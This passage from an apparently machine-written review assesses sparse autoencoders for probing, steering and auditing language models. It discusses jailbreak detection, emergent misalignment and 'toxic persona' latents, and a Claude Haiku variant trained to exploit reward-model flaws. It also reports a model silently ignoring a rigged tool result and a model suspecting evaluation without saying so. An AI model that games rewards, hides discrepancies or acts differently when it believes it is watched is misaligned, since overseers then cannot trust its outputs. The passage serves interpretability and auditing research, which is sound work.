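One-latent probing for single features had a rank correlation of 0.70 with MCC. However, it can't separate good dictionaries from very good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The correlation doesn't contradict the shuffled-decoder result. When encoders and decoders train together, better encoders tend to come with better dictionaries, so probing scores can correlate with dictionary quality even though probing doesn't use the dictionary.

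The two scores advised against in earlier sections did much worse. Targeted probe perturbation had essentially no correlation with MCC at its standard setting. Spurious correlation removal had a correlation of 0.65 at its standard setting of ten latents, but −0.64 when it removed 500. Even at the standard setting, a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

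Chanin couldn't test interpretability scores or RAVEL in this way, because interpretability scores need real text and RAVEL needs a real language model to edit. So nobody has checked these two of the frozen-baseline study's four metrics against known features to see whether they measure what they are supposed to.

### Why the best examples flatter a latent

Automated interpretability tests usually begin with the passages that activate a latent most strongly. A latent can look consistent in those passages but respond to something else when it is weakly active. In a random network, the strongest activations often come from a single token whose vector happens to align with the direction the latent detects.

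Korznikov and colleagues partly avoided this by testing each description on 50 passages that activate the latent at various strengths. The other 50 test passages were random ones that don't activate it, and these are usually easy to rule out.

For example, suppose a latent fires on 1 of every 1,000 passages, all of them about contract law. Its description is "legal text", which fits 10 of every 1,000 passages. The description fits all 50 test passages on which the latent fires and, on average, fewer than one of the 50 random ones, so its expected accuracy is above 99%. In ordinary text, however, the latent fires on only one in ten passages that fit the description.

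A harder test would use legal passages that have nothing to do with contracts. For the "Stark" latent, it would include passages about people with authority that don't contain "Stark", which would show that the description is wrong. Varying the word and its meaning separately would also help distinguish a latent for a token from one for a concept.

### Tests that a latent could fail

A fair test must state beforehand which result would count against the claim. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) gives a good example. The task is to match symbolic items, such as statements in formal mathematics, by comparing their latents, with rare latents weighted more heavily. A random encoder with the same width and sparsity might match them equally well, in which case the weighting would explain the result.

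The researchers decided in advance to keep their claim if the trained autoencoder was significantly better than the random one in at least 12 of 16 comparisons, and to attribute the result to the weighting if the random one was within noise in at least eight. The trained autoencoder did better in 16 of the 17 comparisons they eventually made and tied in the other. This is good evidence that training found something useful for matching, although a latent can be useful without being a variable the model computes with.

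Korznikov and colleagues recommend running their three baselines alongside any new autoencoder design, with several seeds, and reporting the gap on each score separately. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a rejection of autoencoders. Adding a random network would provide a different control, because a frozen dictionary still receives activations from a trained model.

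Beating a random baseline still doesn't show that the model uses a latent as described. Only an intervention can test that. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that the usual descriptions leave out what latents do in the computation, and that it is wrong to assume every latent has a meaning to describe. They instead infer a latent's role from the model's weights, then check the inference by removing latents.

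Another option is to build a language model whose units are easier to identify. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. The model has a wide MLP in which only a few neurons can be active at once. These neurons were much more interpretable than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, so they can serve as a reference for checking a dictionary.

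On this test, transcoders found directions with a 53% higher cosine similarity to the neurons' vectors than ordinary sparse autoencoders did. Transcoders learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. The neurons' vectors come from a network that learned to predict text, unlike the random directions in artificial data. But the model's design forces sparsity on its MLPs, so a method that succeeds on this model might still fail on an ordinary language model.

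## Probing, steering and auditing with the learned directions

If latents match the variables a language model uses, they should be useful in practice. One could detect a concept by reading the value of its latent, and get more of the concept in the output by turning that latent up. In early 2025, three groups compared autoencoders with simpler methods on such tasks, and the simpler methods usually performed better. Autoencoders have been more successful at finding things that nobody had specified in advance.

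### Detecting concepts in 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text and trained several kinds of classifier on these activations. For the autoencoder classifier, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

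Among many autoencoders, some will beat the alternatives on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who picks from a set of methods for each task using separate validation data. They asked whether adding autoencoder classifiers to the set improved results on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues also found no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half the labels flipped. They had expected autoencoders to help more in these difficult conditions, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn noise. When the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, ordinary logistic regression often generalised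 better.

One failure shows that a description can be too broad. A latent for mentions of living rooms classified English texts with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoders when they took each latent's highest value across the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the autoencoder's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers also used the whole text.

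They also compared eight autoencoder designs and found no statistically significant improvement from older to newer ones. In a post about the study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about. But they acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true variables might have only a small advantage over an ordinary classifier. The results are therefore better evidence of how useful the method is than of whether latents match features.

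### Harmful intent and DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar test on one task, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safety training, to some harmful requests. They also wrapped some harmful-looking text in innocuous requests, such as asking only how many words it contained. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new innocuous wrappers.

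A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. No single latent could fit the training data, but a classifier using about 20 latents could. This classifier also did well on further prompts of the same kind, but was clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

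Some of the relevant information was in the reconstruction error. For familiar kinds of prompt, a probe trained on reconstructions had an AUC only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but for new kinds it was 0.048 lower. Smith and colleagues consider several explanations for the rest of the gap. The dictionary may lack some important directions, or it may represent misleading patterns as cleanly as relevant ones. It is also possible that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's variables, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly.

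After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues were more concerned by the lack of many clear successes than by any single failure. They still expected autoencoders to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating unexplained behaviour, and kept them as a tool.

### Steering towards a chosen concept

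In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from published descriptions of autoencoder latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. To test steering, they pushed the model towards a concept while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

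| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, is a fairer baseline for the autoencoder than prompting because developers train models to follow prompts. It beat the autoencoder on both tasks.

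Choosing latents with labelled examples fixed most of the detection problem, so many of the published descriptions were probably poor, but it didn't improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels can help steering too. They matched latents with the tags people give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, kept the 50 best matches from each site, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several sites, steering scored close to LoRA but still below prompting.

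Jørgensen and Hansen, who describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, also found that when a latent's activity matched a tag well, steering with it usually produced the tagged subject. This held even when they hadn't selected latents for their effect on the output, which is evidence that some latents both indicate a subject and can cause the model to produce it. The result doesn't apply to the typical latent, because they kept only the best matches, and randomly chosen latents with published descriptions did about as badly as in AxBench.

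*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that turning up latents involved in refusing requests made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on several unrelated benchmarks, even on safe inputs.

### What an intervention can show

Researchers can judge an intervention on a direction by three criteria:

- **Necessity.** Removing the direction where it is naturally active weakens the behaviour.
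- **Sufficiency.** Adding the direction produces the behaviour where it wouldn't otherwise occur.
- **Specificity.** The model's other behaviour stays the same.

The Golden Gate Bridge intervention showed sufficiency, but only with the feature set to an extreme value. The refusal latents fail the test of specificity, which RAVEL also includes. In the first-letter experiment, the S direction passed the test of necessity on the word "short". A direction can fail that test even if the model uses it, because another part of the network may supply the same information.

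Steering can succeed with a direction that is not one of the model's variables. Suppose a model stores "formal" along $(1, 0)$ and "legal" along $(0, 1)$, and each raises the score of the word "hereby" by 1 per unit. Adding the vector $(0.71, 0.71)$, which has a length of about one, raises the score by about 1.41. This mixture is the most effective steering vector of that length, even though the model uses two separate variables. If $g$ is the gradient of a word's score with respect to the activation, adding a small vector $v$ changes the score by about $g \cdot v$, so any small vector with a positive dot product with $g$ will raise the score.

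A direction can also be good for reading a variable but bad for changing it, as the linear probe in AxBench was. Take two features with directions $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The vector $r = (1, -0.75)$ measures feature 1 perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with $f_1$ and 0 with $f_2$. But

$$r \approx 1.56 f_1 - 0.94 f_2$$

so adding $r$ to an activation also removes a large amount of feature 2. Autoencoders partly avoid this problem by having separate encoder and decoder vectors, and people normally steer with the decoder vector.

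To show that a direction is one of the model's variables, researchers would have to change the activation along it by amounts that occur in ordinary text and see the effects they had predicted. They would also have to show that other directions, including mixtures, explain the model's behaviour less well. Steering benchmarks don't test this, so a high score wouldn't prove that latents are variables, and a low score could be due to poor descriptions of the latents or unsuitable steering strengths.

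### Finding concepts in collections of text

Autoencoders have been more successful when the user doesn't know which concept to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a method that Movva and others developed for finding out, for example, what makes people click on a headline:

1. Turn each headline into an embedding and encode it with a sparse autoencoder.
2. Select the latents that best predict the number of clicks.
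3. Have a language model compare headlines that activate a latent with headlines that don't, and describe the difference.
4. Label headlines for the described concept directly, and test whether it predicts clicks.

The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases, prompting a language model, or the same procedure without an autoencoder. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

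This method can tolerate unreliable latents because its last step no longer uses them. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 headlines mention protests and the latent fires on only half of those. The latent would be a poor detector, but 500 headlines may be enough to show that protests are associated with clicks. A language model can then label all 1,000 headlines that mention protests.

With thousands of latents, some will predict clicks by chance, so the final test is essential. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes testing hypotheses on as large a scale as generating them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the second step to account for other variables, so one could look for what predicts clicks apart from, say, headline length.

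People have also used sparse autoencoders to study the output of language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Grok-4 asked users for more context much more often than GPT-5 did. Peng and colleagues mention another study that found that people comparing chatbot replies often preferred toxic ones.

These are good reasons to use autoencoders, but the method would work just as well with latents that only track regularities in the text.

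### Tracing misaligned behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI looked for latents in GPT-4o that could cause this. The latent that best steered the original model towards misalignment fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks, it responds most to those that tell the model to play a different character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent.

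The autoencoder was trained on GPT-4o's base model, using the model's original training text, so the direction existed before the harmful fine-tuning. This is consistent with fine-tuning strengthening something the model had already learned.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened latents for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened some related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers. Steering that works in both directions is better evidence than steering that works in one, although a mixture of variables could also produce this result.

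Anthropic has used latents to investigate unexplained behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model used a calculation tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The researchers investigated why with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent contributes to an output. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool call, and they outweighed one for numbers ending in 92 when the model answered. The model had apparently worked out the answer in advance. Anthropic was still developing sparse autoencoders in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented early work on "turn-averaged" autoencoders.

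### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues propose that sparse autoencoders are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. Someone who can already name a concept can collect examples and train a probe, or prompt the model. A probe can also use information that the autoencoder's reconstruction loses. But neither probing nor prompting produces a list of thousands of candidate concepts to search for relevant ones.

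This explains most of the results above. Kantamneni, Smith, Wu and their colleagues started with a named concept, while the headline method and the persona studies started with an outcome to explain. The two uses can also be combined, since researchers first discovered the persona latents and then steered with them.

However, autoencoders don't always have an advantage in discovery. A latent that responds to question marks helped Smith and colleagues notice that only the harmless examples in an early version of their data contained questions. They doubt that linear probes alone would have led them to this. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers could reveal similar problems. In one dataset, texts by ChatGPT tended to end in a full stop and texts by people in a space. They first found this through a punctuation latent, but when they ran a logistic regression classifier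 on other text, the classifier also responded mainly to punctuation. Autoencoders may still be more convenient, because their latents already have descriptions and separate latents can reveal several patterns at once.

A more serious problem is that the dictionary may not contain the unknown concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, from synthetic documents describing a fictional Oxford study. AI agents had to discover both the model's odd behaviour and the reason for it.

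An autoencoder trained on general text didn't reliably help the agents. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models. In an earlier study with the same model, agents succeeded only when the autoencoder's training data included the synthetic documents. Autoencoders can therefore help find unknown concepts only if their training data and width allow them to represent those concepts.

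### Describing activations in words

The same paper introduced natural language autoencoders, which replace the list of latents with a written description. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a text $t$. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to recover the activation. The loss is the reconstruction error:

$$L = \|h - R(t)\|^2$$

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model being studied, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The researchers first train both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, while training the reconstructor to recover it more accurately. Explained variance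 is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

The loss has no sparsity term and the method uses no dictionary, so readable output requires neither. Much of the readability seems to come from the summaries and from a penalty that keeps the verbaliser from changing too much. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The descriptions are also under 500 tokens long, so the verbaliser has to be selective. This limit may serve some of the same purpose as sparsity in an ordinary autoencoder.

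Reconstructing activations from descriptions gives little evidence about whether the activations are sparse sums, because the reconstructor is a language model that could recover them from many kinds of description. The reconstructor might also capture information that isn't stored along fixed directions, which a sparse autoencoder would miss.

### Whether the descriptions are faithful

Good reconstruction is the first reason to trust the descriptions, because the reconstructor can recover the activation only if the text contains information about it. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the two models were not relying mainly on a private code.

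Descriptions can allow good reconstruction and still contain false claims about the input. They often do, and the rate of false claims didn't fall during training. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking whether an individual claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur at several tokens.

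Interventions provide more direct evidence. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". Steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

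Claims about what a model believes are harder to verify. During audits, descriptions sometimes indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions mentioned being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were counted, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. This suggests that the rate is useful for comparisons, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

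Descriptions also take more compute than sparse autoencoders and probes, which need only simple calculations. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

In the audit of the altered Haiku model, natural language autoencoders helped agents find the cause of the misbehaviour even without access to the model's training data. Some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study, although the autoencoder's training text never mentioned it. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained knowledge of the study. That knowledge is useful in an audit, but it means the study's name may have come from the verbaliser's weights and not from the activation. One could test this by giving the same verbaliser activations from an unaltered Haiku. If it still named the study, the name couldn't have come from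 those activations.
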